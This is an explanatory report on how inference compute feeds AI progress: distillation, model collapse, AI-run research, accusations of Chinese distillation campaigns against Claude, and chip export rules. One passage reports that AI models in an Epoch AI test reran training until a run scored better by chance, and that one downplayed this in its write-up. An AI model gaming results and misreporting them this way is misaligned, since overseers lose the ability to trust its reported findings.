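Distillation gave better results on every test and used a tenth of the chip-hours. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to the teacher's feedback on every token, which carries far more information than a single score for the whole attempt.

The 1,800 chip-hours exclude the compute used to make the teacher, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning. Distillation therefore still depends on reinforcement learning, but a developer can do this compute-intensive step once and pass the results on to several smaller models, as Alibaba did with six members of the Qwen3 family.

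Alibaba also suggests that distillation expanded the range of problems the student could solve. With 64 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the share the student solved at least once rose from 90% to 93.3% after distillation, but stayed at 90% after reinforcement learning. However, the test has only 30 problems, so the difference is a single problem, as it was on AIME 2025.

### What a student one-tenth the size saves and loses

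Suppose a developer serves a trillion tokens a day with a model of 70 billion parameters, and a student with 7 billion can handle 80% of the traffic. At the same utilisation, the large model needs 20% of the original capacity and the student needs 8%. The developer has freed 72% of its serving capacity, which it could use in either of two ways:

- **More users:** it could serve about 3.6 times as many people with the same mix of models.
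- **More rollouts:** the large model could generate another 720 billion tokens a day, or 72 million rollouts of 10,000 tokens each. That is 45 times as many as in the earlier worked example, although training on them would take more chips.

Distilling the student on 15 trillion tokens would take about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, most of it for running the teacher. Using the student would free about 10²³ FLOP a day, so the developer would recover the training compute in 27 days. With ordinary pre-training followed by a short period of distillation, which is closer to what Alibaba did, recovering it would take about 6 days.

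The saving is smaller if the student needs more tokens than the large model to answer the same questions. If it needed three times as many, the developer would free 56% of its capacity instead of 72%.

The student also loses some ability. In the Qwen3 family, the students closest to one-tenth the size of the 32-billion-parameter teacher have 4 billion parameters (one-eighth its size) and 1.7 billion (about one-nineteenth). All the scores below are with reasoning switched on.

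| Test | 32 billion | 4 billion | 1.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 97.2 | 97.0 | 93.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 72.9 | 65.6 | 36.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 65.7 | 54.2 | 33.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 68.4 | 55.9 | 40.1 |
| INCLUDE (regional knowledge in 44 languages) | 73.7 | 61.8 | 51.8 |
| Creative Writing v3 | 81.0 | 61.1 | 48.0 |

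The 4-billion-parameter model scores almost as high as the larger model on MATH-500, perhaps because that test is too easy to show a difference between them. It scores 7 points lower on harder mathematics, about 12 lower on programming, science and regional knowledge, and 20 lower on creative writing. Distillation explains only part of the smaller models' abilities, since Alibaba also pre-trained each of them on 36 trillion tokens.

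Extra attempts can make up for some of the accuracy lost by using a smaller model. In the comparison with reinforcement learning, the distilled 8-billion-parameter model solved 74.4% of AIME 2024 problems on average in one attempt, against 81.4% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Given 64 attempts at each problem, the smaller model solved 93.3% of them at least once, using about as much compute as the larger model would use for 16 attempts. This helps only if the developer can tell which answer is right. Small distilled models therefore suit routine requests and the production of training data on checkable problems, but they are a poor substitute for the large model on writing, specialist knowledge or tasks that nobody can easily check.

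## Do these feedback loops compound or run down?

A developer can use extra inference compute to get better outputs than its model usually produces, train on them, and repeat the process with the improved model. Progress speeds up if each round makes the next at least as productive. If each round adds less or takes more compute than the last, the loop runs down, and extra capacity to run models eventually helps the developer little. Using models to do research creates another loop, with different limits.

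### Iterated distillation and amplification

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed a general form of the first loop, called iterated distillation and amplification. It alternates between two steps:

1. Amplification runs the model many times on each problem, for example by having it reason at length or search through options, to get a better answer than it would give at once.
2. Distillation trains a model to give that better answer directly.

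The new model then goes back to the first step. Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) compared this loop to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, but his own scheme was meant for tasks that have no ready-made score. In OpenAI's account of the idea, people break a slightly larger task into pieces that the current model can already solve, and the combined solution becomes training data for the next model. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which started with a training signal, this process has to build one up as it goes.

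### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero is the clearest success of this kind of loop. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, presented it as a step towards programs that become superhuman without human input. Ord describes each round as follows:

1. A neural network looks at a board and estimates how likely a skilled player is to choose each move, and how likely the current player is to win.
2. Two copies play 25,000 games against each other. Before each move, a search program runs the network thousands of times to look at possible moves and replies.
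3. Training brings the network's move estimates closer to the moves that the search preferred, and its winning estimates closer to the actual results.
4. The improved network guides the search in the next round.

After 36 hours, the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to none.

Progress stopped after 40 days and 29 million games, when the network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search's choices. The program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, was 5,185 with search, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee. Without search it was 3,055, roughly the level of a human professional. So the network had learned only part of what the search could do, and the program still needed a lot of inference on every move to play at its best.

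The rules of Go made this possible because a program can use them to determine the winner without mistakes and with almost no compute. Self-play also kept the difficulty right, because each copy faced an equally strong opponent as it improved. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, notes that people measure a Go program's success on a single axis, with no separate question about whether it has the right goal. A language model, by contrast, can get better at satisfying its checker without becoming more useful.

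At 25,000 games a round, 29 million games make about 1,160 rounds. Developers of language models go through far fewer. According to RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, DeepSeek made its R1 model with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning on selected outputs, and then more reinforcement learning, which is one full round and part of another. According to Ord, a longer series could fail by plateauing quickly, taking too long per round, needing a larger model each time, or requiring years of engineering.

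### When a round adds more than it loses

The loop compounds only if each round adds more ability than selection errors and lost diversity remove, and if the resources needed for a round don't grow faster than the gain.

Suppose the first round raises a model's score by 10 points and each later round adds 80% as much as the one before. The total gain can never reach 50 points. If each round also costs twice as much as the last, the first five rounds add about 34 points for 31 times the cost of the first round. The next five add about 11 points for 992 times the cost of the first round.

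As problems get harder, a larger share of the answers selected for training are wrong. Suppose a checker accepts every right answer and 2% of wrong ones. If the model gets 10% of its attempts right, about 85% of the accepted answers are right. If it gets only 1% right, the figure drops to 34%, and most of the new training data is wrong. A checker that was good enough in an early round can therefore be too inaccurate for later rounds with harder problems.

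### Model collapse

Training on model output also reduces diversity. If a fact appears in one of every 10,000 documents, and a model that has learned that frequency perfectly writes 10,000 new ones, there is a 37% chance that none of them contain the fact. If none do, a model trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can any model trained only on that model's output.

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when models are trained on earlier models' output for several generations. They fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement dataset, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When none of the original text was kept, later models made more errors and lost the rarer parts of the original data. In one example,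 a passage about church architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits by the ninth generation. Keeping 10% of the original data greatly reduced the damage.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested two ways of training models on text generated by earlier models. In each round, the new text either replaced the earlier data or was added to it. Small language models trained on simple children's stories got steadily worse when the data was replaced, but not when it accumulated. For linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, they calculated that the error from noise after n rounds is n times the first-round error with replacement, but never more than π²/6 (about 1.64) times that error with accumulation.

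When data accumulates, the dataset grows every round, and so does the compute needed to train on all of it. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) let the data accumulate but trained each model on a sample of fixed size. Performance got worse slowly instead of collapsing. Dohmatob and colleagues (2025) reached a more pessimistic result in *Strong Model Collapse*, proving that in a regression model, even 1% synthetic data can stop further data from helping.

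None of these experiments had a good way to discard bad outputs, which is the main way they differ from what developers do. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng et al., 2025) added a checker and found that even an imperfect one could prevent collapse in tests on matrix calculations and news summaries. Developers also keep human text in the mixture, as DatologyAI did when it trained on 60% web pages. Model collapse is therefore a real danger for a developer that is careless or that scrapes other models' output from the web without filtering it. But the experiments are weak evidence that the loop must fail for a developer that keeps its old data and checks what it adds.

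### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning needs some successful attempts to learn from, so it might only make existing abilities more reliable. In that case, the loop would stop once the model could reliably do what it previously did only occasionally.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) found evidence for this. It compared models before and after reinforcement learning by giving them many attempts at each problem and counting how many problems each model solved at least once. The trained models did better with one attempt, but when both had dozens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and often solved more.

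A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning raises its success rate to 50%, the model does much better on a single attempt, but its chance of success in 256 attempts rises only from 92% to nearly 100%. If training also reduces its success rate on another problem from 1% to zero, the trained model solves fewer of the two problems in 256 attempts, on average.

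Two replies challenge this conclusion. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) argues that a model with many attempts can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Answers in the AIME mathematics competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right answer about 23% of the time. When Wen and colleagues counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models kept their advantage. In *ProRL*, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks, and it then solved some problems that the original model had failed on every attempt.

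All of these studies used models and training runs that are small by the standards of late 2026, so they don't settle what happens at the frontier. The distinction also matters less for long tasks. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the task about 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it completes the task about 82% of the time. A model that becomes more reliable at familiar steps can therefore start to complete new tasks, and its successes can become training data for the next round.

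#### How gains change with more compute

Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the returns to more training directly. They used more than 400,000 chip-hours and found that scores followed an S-shaped curve:

score = start + (ceiling − start) ÷ (1 + (M ÷ C)ᴮ)

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model reaches 75% of the possible gain at three times M, 90% at nine times M and 99% at 99 times M. Many changes to the training method made learning more efficient without raising the ceiling, but some did raise it.

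The curve describes one model on one set of problems, so a developer can start a new curve by adding harder problems or using a better starting model. Inference capacity mostly determines how quickly the developer gets through its existing problems. How far the loop can go depends more on the supply of new problems that the model sometimes solves and a program can check.

Progress on such problems has not run down so far. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, rates tasks by how long people take to finish them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the length of task frontier models could complete had been doubling every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities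 were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success was a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful.

### Models working as researchers

A developer can also use inference compute to have models write its software, run experiments and propose new methods. The gain comes from better algorithms, so the models' outputs don't have to be good training data.

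AI 2027, published in April 2025, forecast how a leading developer might divide its compute as this kind of work grew, and described the forecast as a best guess.

| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Generating synthetic data | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 4% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 13% |
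| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 2% | 4% |

The developer's total compute grows 60-fold over this period, so compute for serving customers grows about 24-fold even though its share falls. Compute for running AI researchers grows 360-fold. Its share stops growing at 6% because by then the developer would have plenty of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

*Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes one attempt to automate that testing, a system that can implement hundreds of model-generated ideas for pre-training and post-training, run them in parallel and feed back the results. Checking an idea about training still requires training a model, whereas checking a game of Go takes almost no compute.

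#### Faster engineering and better ideas

AI has clearly made engineering faster. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa considers the case where the rest of the job is a strict bottleneck. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would at most double the speed. Anthropic's code output rose by much more than that, so either AI also sped up the rest of the work or much of the extra code adds little.

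OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was more successful at carrying out a known process than at inventing a better one. The Decoder reports that Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly underspecified prompt. But it did poorly when Epoch AI asked it for a new post-training method.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes that test. Epoch AI gave 3,000 chip-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, without internet access, and asked them to beat a strong existing method. It compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. The technique came from a recent paper by human researchers that neither model had seen.

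On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but it made training much slower. At similar running times, it achieved 15%. Sol also seems to have achieved this by copying older methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its own reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. A person would therefore have to check any result carefully, which would use up some of the time that AI saves.

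Newer models did better, but they probably had the human paper in their training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of the method. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so the models had trouble both thinking of a research idea and carrying one out. The test covers a single technique and a modest budget. Owen and Bye say that models a year earlier would have scored far worse.

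#### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Evidence from inside Anthropic suggests that AI can speed up progress considerably without replacing researchers. A small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing staff for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, on an index of benchmark scores that included unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year.

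The size of the effect is uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where reinforcement learning works best, so some of the improvement may come from training on more checkable problems, whoever did the research.

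Doubling overall progress would require a much larger increase in research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger in three steps:

1. A model's ability depends on both algorithms and training compute. If only the algorithms improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments stays on its old path, labour must increase by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
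3. Faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner, so the increase must keep growing. Cotra's rough estimate for the increase needed now is tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold increase. Cotra warns that this could compound very quickly, because better models would speed up researchers further. But the third step works against compounding, since AI must contribute more each year just to keep progress at its new pace.

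More chips may also explain part of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had good reason to add compute for experiments as its researchers got faster, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × R&D compute⁰·⁴⁵

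Anthropic's accounts suggest that its compute for research and other uses grew about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. By this formula, that growth alone would multiply software progress by about 2.1. Not all of that increase counts as acceleration, because Anthropic already needed growing compute to maintain its earlier pace. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, but compute for experiments still could.

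The same formula gives a rough idea of how much inference the research loop can use. If AI labour grew in proportion to the compute spent running it, and AI did all the research, a developer should spend 55% of its research compute on AI researchers and 45% on experiments. AI 2027 forecasts about 15% for AI researchers and 85% for experiments in late 2027. The lower figure for AI researchers may be more realistic, because running more copies of a model in parallel is unlikely to produce proportionally more useful research. For now, poor research judgement limits how much models can do without people. If their judgement improves, the next limit is likely to be chips for experiments, and extra chips that are good only for running models would add little.

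## How much can a developer learn from a rival's model outputs?

A developer can send questions to a rival's public service and train on the answers, which uses the rival's chips instead of its own to generate the training data. US companies and agencies say that Chinese developers have done this on a large scale, but researchers disagree about how much of China's progress it explains.

A developer can learn less from a rival's service than from its own teacher model. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that these services return only text, without the probabilities that distillation in the strict sense needs. In Alibaba's comparison, a student that had already trained on a teacher's text improved a good deal more once it learned from a teacher's probabilities. A developer that copies from a rival has to make that second improvement some other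 way.

### Anthropic's accusations

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of breaking its terms of service by training on Claude's answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Developer | Exchanges | What the requests targeted | How Anthropic identified the developer |
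|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive content | Account data led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision | Account data matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools | Account and infrastructure data, with timing that matched its product plans |

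Some of the requests were for more than answers to imitate. DeepSeek had Claude grade responses against written criteria, and those grades could serve as the scores for reinforcement learning. Anthropic says developers also use such campaigns to generate tens of thousands of practice tasks.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax moved nearly half of its requests to the new version within 24 hours. That suggests MiniMax expected a better model to produce better training data.

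Anthropic described its evidence but published no logs, so outsiders can't check the number of exchanges or who was behind them. Even an accurate count wouldn't show how many of the answers MiniMax trained on, or how much they helped. Moonshot and MiniMax had not formally responded when iTiger's *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* appeared.

All three companies publish many of their finished models, so outsiders can examine them. Some Chinese models call themselves Claude, but Denain and Wu give this little weight as evidence of distillation in the case of Z.ai's GLM-5, because a model could pick up the habit from AI-written text on the web. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) offers a more systematic test that compares how likely the student and a suspected teacher are to produce particular sentences. The test could partly distinguish the true teacher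 from a false one, but it relies on the teacher's probabilities, so outsiders would probably need Anthropic's help to run it on Claude.

### Other accusations and China's response

OpenAI had made a similar complaint eleven days earlier in a memo to a US House committee. Bloomberg News, which saw the memo, reported in the Taipei Times (2026) that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories. The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat* adds that OpenAI had seen DeepSeek employees write code to collect outputs automatically. DeepSeek did not immediately respond.

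In June, Anthropic told US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in about six weeks, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That is more than twice the number Anthropic had attributed to MiniMax. Alibaba did not immediately respond either.

The US government made its fullest accusations of distillation in September, in a joint cybersecurity advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies said DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

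Part of the agencies' account conflicts with the models' release dates. They say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its V3 and R1 models, but their list of sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released the original V3 in December 2024 and R1 a month later, so most of the listed models could have helped only with later versions. The agencies also object that DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 leaves out the true cost of distilled data. They may be right, since the list includes older OpenAI models, but most of the listed models came out too late to have contributed to the original V3.

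China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations, saying that they lacked evidence and ignored the very short time between American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET). *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that after the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

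The ministry's point about timing has some merit, but MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model shows that a developer can start collecting answers within a day. It can also add them late in training, though the less time it has, the less they can contribute.

Timing is also central to the dispute over Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). The three agencies later said the same. But Lambert argues in *How distillation is used today* that Fable 5 probably came out too late to have affected K3. Neither side has published evidence that would settle the dispute.

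### How far the practice has spread

Reuters found that distillation from American models had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry in China (*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite*, AsiaOne, November 17, 2026). It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Companies had built software to automate distillation and hired specialists to prepare the data. Government documents encouraged distillation in general, to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but did not tell companies to copy American models.

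A project may need little copied text. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, producing 10,750 examples for training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. Alibaba researchers later used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

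American developers also learn from Chinese models. Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early post-training data for its Inkling model, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Moonshot lets anyone download K2.5, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competing models.

### How much compute does the copying take?

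Anthropic hasn't published the length of the exchanges or the size of its models, so any estimate needs assumptions. Suppose Claude wrote 2,000 tokens in each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges and used 100 billion parameters for each token.

- **Tokens:** 13 million × 2,000 = 26 billion
- **Compute to generate them:** 2 × 100 billion × 26 billion = 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is about 0.05% of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run. At 10% utilisation, it takes about 14,600 H100 chip-hours, or two H100s running for ten months.

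The exchanges may have been much longer, because coding agents write a lot. Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. On that assumption, MiniMax collected 130 to 325 billion tokens, and generating them took as much compute as 0.26 to 0.65% of the same training run. The top figure is about 183,000 chip-hours. Denain and Wu put MiniMax's spending on R&D compute at $141 million in the year to September 2025, which would have rented about 70 million chip-hours at $2 each. The estimate of 183,000 leaves out the compute Claude needed to read the prompts, but the true figure would have to be almost 40 times as high to reach a tenth of MiniMax's R&D compute.

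MiniMax could therefore have generated this much text on its own chips, but it lacked a model that could write answers as good as Claude's. For distillation, access to a strong model's outputs may matter more than how much deployment hardware a developer has.

Paying for the answers could be a bigger obstacle than generating them. Fortune reports that Fable, a later Claude model, costs $50 per million output tokens. At that price, 26 billion tokens would cost $1.3 million and 325 billion would cost about $16 million, a little over a tenth of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute that year. The three agencies say that Chinese developers saved money by buying subscriptions in bulk.

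Training a student with 30 billion active parameters once on 26 billion tokens takes about 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or some 5,300 chip-hours at 25% utilisation. This small requirement gives little support to Anthropic's argument that distillation strengthens the case for chip export controls because large-scale extraction itself requires advanced chips. Chip limits would do much more to restrict the student's pre-training and reinforcement learning, which copied text can't replace.

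### What can a student learn from copied answers?

Early attempts to copy a rival's model mostly transferred its style. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of data from ChatGPT. Human raters judged the models' answers competitive with ChatGPT's. But the models improved little, if at all, on tasks that the training data didn't cover well, and they were less accurate than ChatGPT, though they sounded like it. The researchers concluded that open developers would gain more from building better base models.

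Two things have changed since then. On the lower assumption, MiniMax's 26 billion tokens would be more than 170 times as much text. Teacher models now also write out their reasoning, which shows a student model how to reach an answer.

*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) measured how much a teacher model's reasoning helps a student model learn. The researchers trained the student to carry out tasks on websites, using records of the teacher doing such tasks, and varied how much of the teacher's reasoning the records included.

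| Teacher's reasoning in the training data | Student's success rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| Each passage cut to 500 characters | 31.0% |
| Each passage cut to 250 characters | 26.8% |

Cutting the reasoning short did more harm than removing it, perhaps because the student learned to stop mid-thought. Giving the teacher a larger thinking budget also lowered the student's success rate, to 24.4%. The researchers suspect that this teacher did more of its thinking out of view and showed only a summary. A company can therefore make its model harder to copy by hiding the reasoning, but a student can still learn something from the actions alone. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot both tried to get Claude to reconstruct its reasoning.

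The strongest model isn't always the best teacher. *Tailoring the Curriculum* (2026) found that the value of reasoning data depends on how well it suits the student model. *TraceForge* (2026) got better results from reasoning written in a style familiar to the student than from a stronger teacher's own reasoning. Lambert says that two leading open projects, OpenThoughts and Olmo, have struggled to replace their existing teachers with the strongest models. Training well on another model's outputs is thus a research problem, and a developer that solves it may be able to use a model that anyone can download as its teacher.

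### How much of China's progress does copying explain?

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Anthropic makes the slightly weaker claim that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on American models. Just Security likewise argues that DeepSeek's apparent efficiency did not come from engineering alone. According to the three agencies, distillation greatly shortens development and makes it cheaper. They also treat the scale of the campaigns as proof that distillation is central to the companies' work, although scale shows only how much effort the companies made.

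Researchers who train models themselves tend to be more sceptical. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that copied data mostly gives a model its first examples of how to reason, before reinforcement learning produces the large gains. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own rollouts, and a rival's answers can't replace them. DeepSeek trained one reasoning model from a base model by reinforcement learning alone, which showed that the first examples aren't strictly necessary, though training without them was less efficient. Beren knows the practice at first hand but also has an interest in defending it, because Beren's employer, Zyphra, trains on other models' outputs too.

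Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, distinguishes between the three companies that Anthropic named. In *Interconnects*, he judged that 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model. The figures on reinforcement learning support his judgment. If a typical update needs about 8,000 rollouts and Claude graded one rollout in every exchange, it could have graded enough for fewer than 19 updates.

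He thinks the Moonshot and MiniMax data could have made a real difference to post-training. He estimates that the two companies' data came to 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion, and he considers ten times that amount reasonable. But he doubts that copying is crucial to Chinese models' performance after post-training, and he expects it to matter less as reinforcement learning grows. He sees the clearest benefit when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics, and needs good examples to start from.

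Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations also disputed the US official's view, telling Reuters that distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. A developer can also catch up in other ways. Denain and Wu point out that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that knowing something is possible helps a company decide where to put its effort.

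The disagreement is hard to resolve because nobody has published the most useful experiment, which would train the same large model with and without a rival's outputs, then apply the same reinforcement learning to both versions. Some copying may also have gone undetected, so the true totals could be much larger. On the present evidence, copied outputs probably save a developer that is behind months of work on particular skills, but counts of exchanges aren't strong enough evidence that copying is the main reason for China's progress.

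### Catching up and overtaking

Copying helps most with what the teacher can already do. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's breakthroughs. Kratsios wrote in an April White House memo, quoted by Asia Times, that models built this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that British and American government testers rated Kimi K3's cyber abilities well below those of other frontier models. That result is consistent with uneven copying, but also with a developer that copied nothing and focused on other skills.

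A student model can still outperform its teacher. Its developer can discard the teacher's wrong answers, train the student on different skills from several teachers, and then improve it further with reinforcement learning. Lambert gives the example of Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet, which for a time outperformed the larger Opus models. He thinks this was partly because Anthropic had distilled Sonnet well from them.

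Advancing the frontier is harder than catching up to it, because no teacher model can supply the answers yet. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* notes that the companies with the most compute made many of the most important advances, including reasoning models, and it sees no reason to expect developers with less compute to innovate faster. A developer could therefore stay close behind its rivals by copying them, but still lack the chips to run the experiments needed to overtake them.

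### If rivals cut off access

US companies are trying to make copying harder by checking who their customers are, looking for suspicious patterns of use and sharing information with each other. The three agencies also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that honest customers who come under suspicion would unknowingly get worse answers. Lambert doubts that companies can stop copying completely while they sell access to their best models, though they could keep those models inside their own products.

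If they did succeed, Chinese developers would have other sources of data. American companies pay human experts billions of dollars to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and Beren sees no reason why Chinese companies couldn't do the same at home. This would be slower and more expensive than copying. A developer could also train on its own model's successful attempts, though this would take more inference on its own chips. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories most, because large technology companies have valuable data from their own products.

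## Which chips do serving and data generation need, and which rules restrict them?

Serving customers and generating rollouts need chips with large, fast memory. Training depends more on fast arithmetic and fast links between chips. The first US export controls on AI chips covered only arithmetic speed and link speed, so Nvidia's H20 could comply and still run models well. Later rules also cover memory speed and the use of chips in other countries.

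### Reading prompts and writing answers

When a model reads a prompt, the chip fetches each parameter from memory once and uses it for thousands of tokens in parallel, so reading time depends mainly on how fast the chip does arithmetic. When the model writes its answer, the chip has to fetch every active parameter again for each token.

An H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read all the parameters of a 70-billion-parameter model from memory, at one byte per parameter, but less than a tenth of a millisecond to do the arithmetic for one token. Chips therefore generate answers for many users at once, so that each read serves all of them. But each conversation has its own working data, called the KV cache, which the chip must keep in memory and reread for every new token. In a common design for a model of this size, the cache for a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 3.3 gigabytes (GB).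 So memory capacity limits how many conversations a chip can handle at once, and memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads its memory, limits how fast it generates each answer.

Training processes many tokens in parallel, as reading a prompt does, so it benefits from fast arithmetic. A large run also spreads the work over thousands of chips, which must combine their parameter adjustments after every step. For this model, the adjustments total 140 GB at two bytes each, so slow links leave the chips waiting. Serving needs fast links within a group of chips that share one copy of the model, but groups serving different customers don't need to exchange data.

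The table compares three Nvidia chips with Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which came out in 2026. The first four rows come from the manufacturers' specifications, and the rest are calculations. US rules measure a chip's computing power by its total processing performance (TPP), which is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes.

| | H20 | H100 | H200 | Ascend 950PR |
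|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 296 | 1,979 | 1,979 | 1,000 |
| Memory capacity (GB) | 96 | 80 | 141 | 128 |
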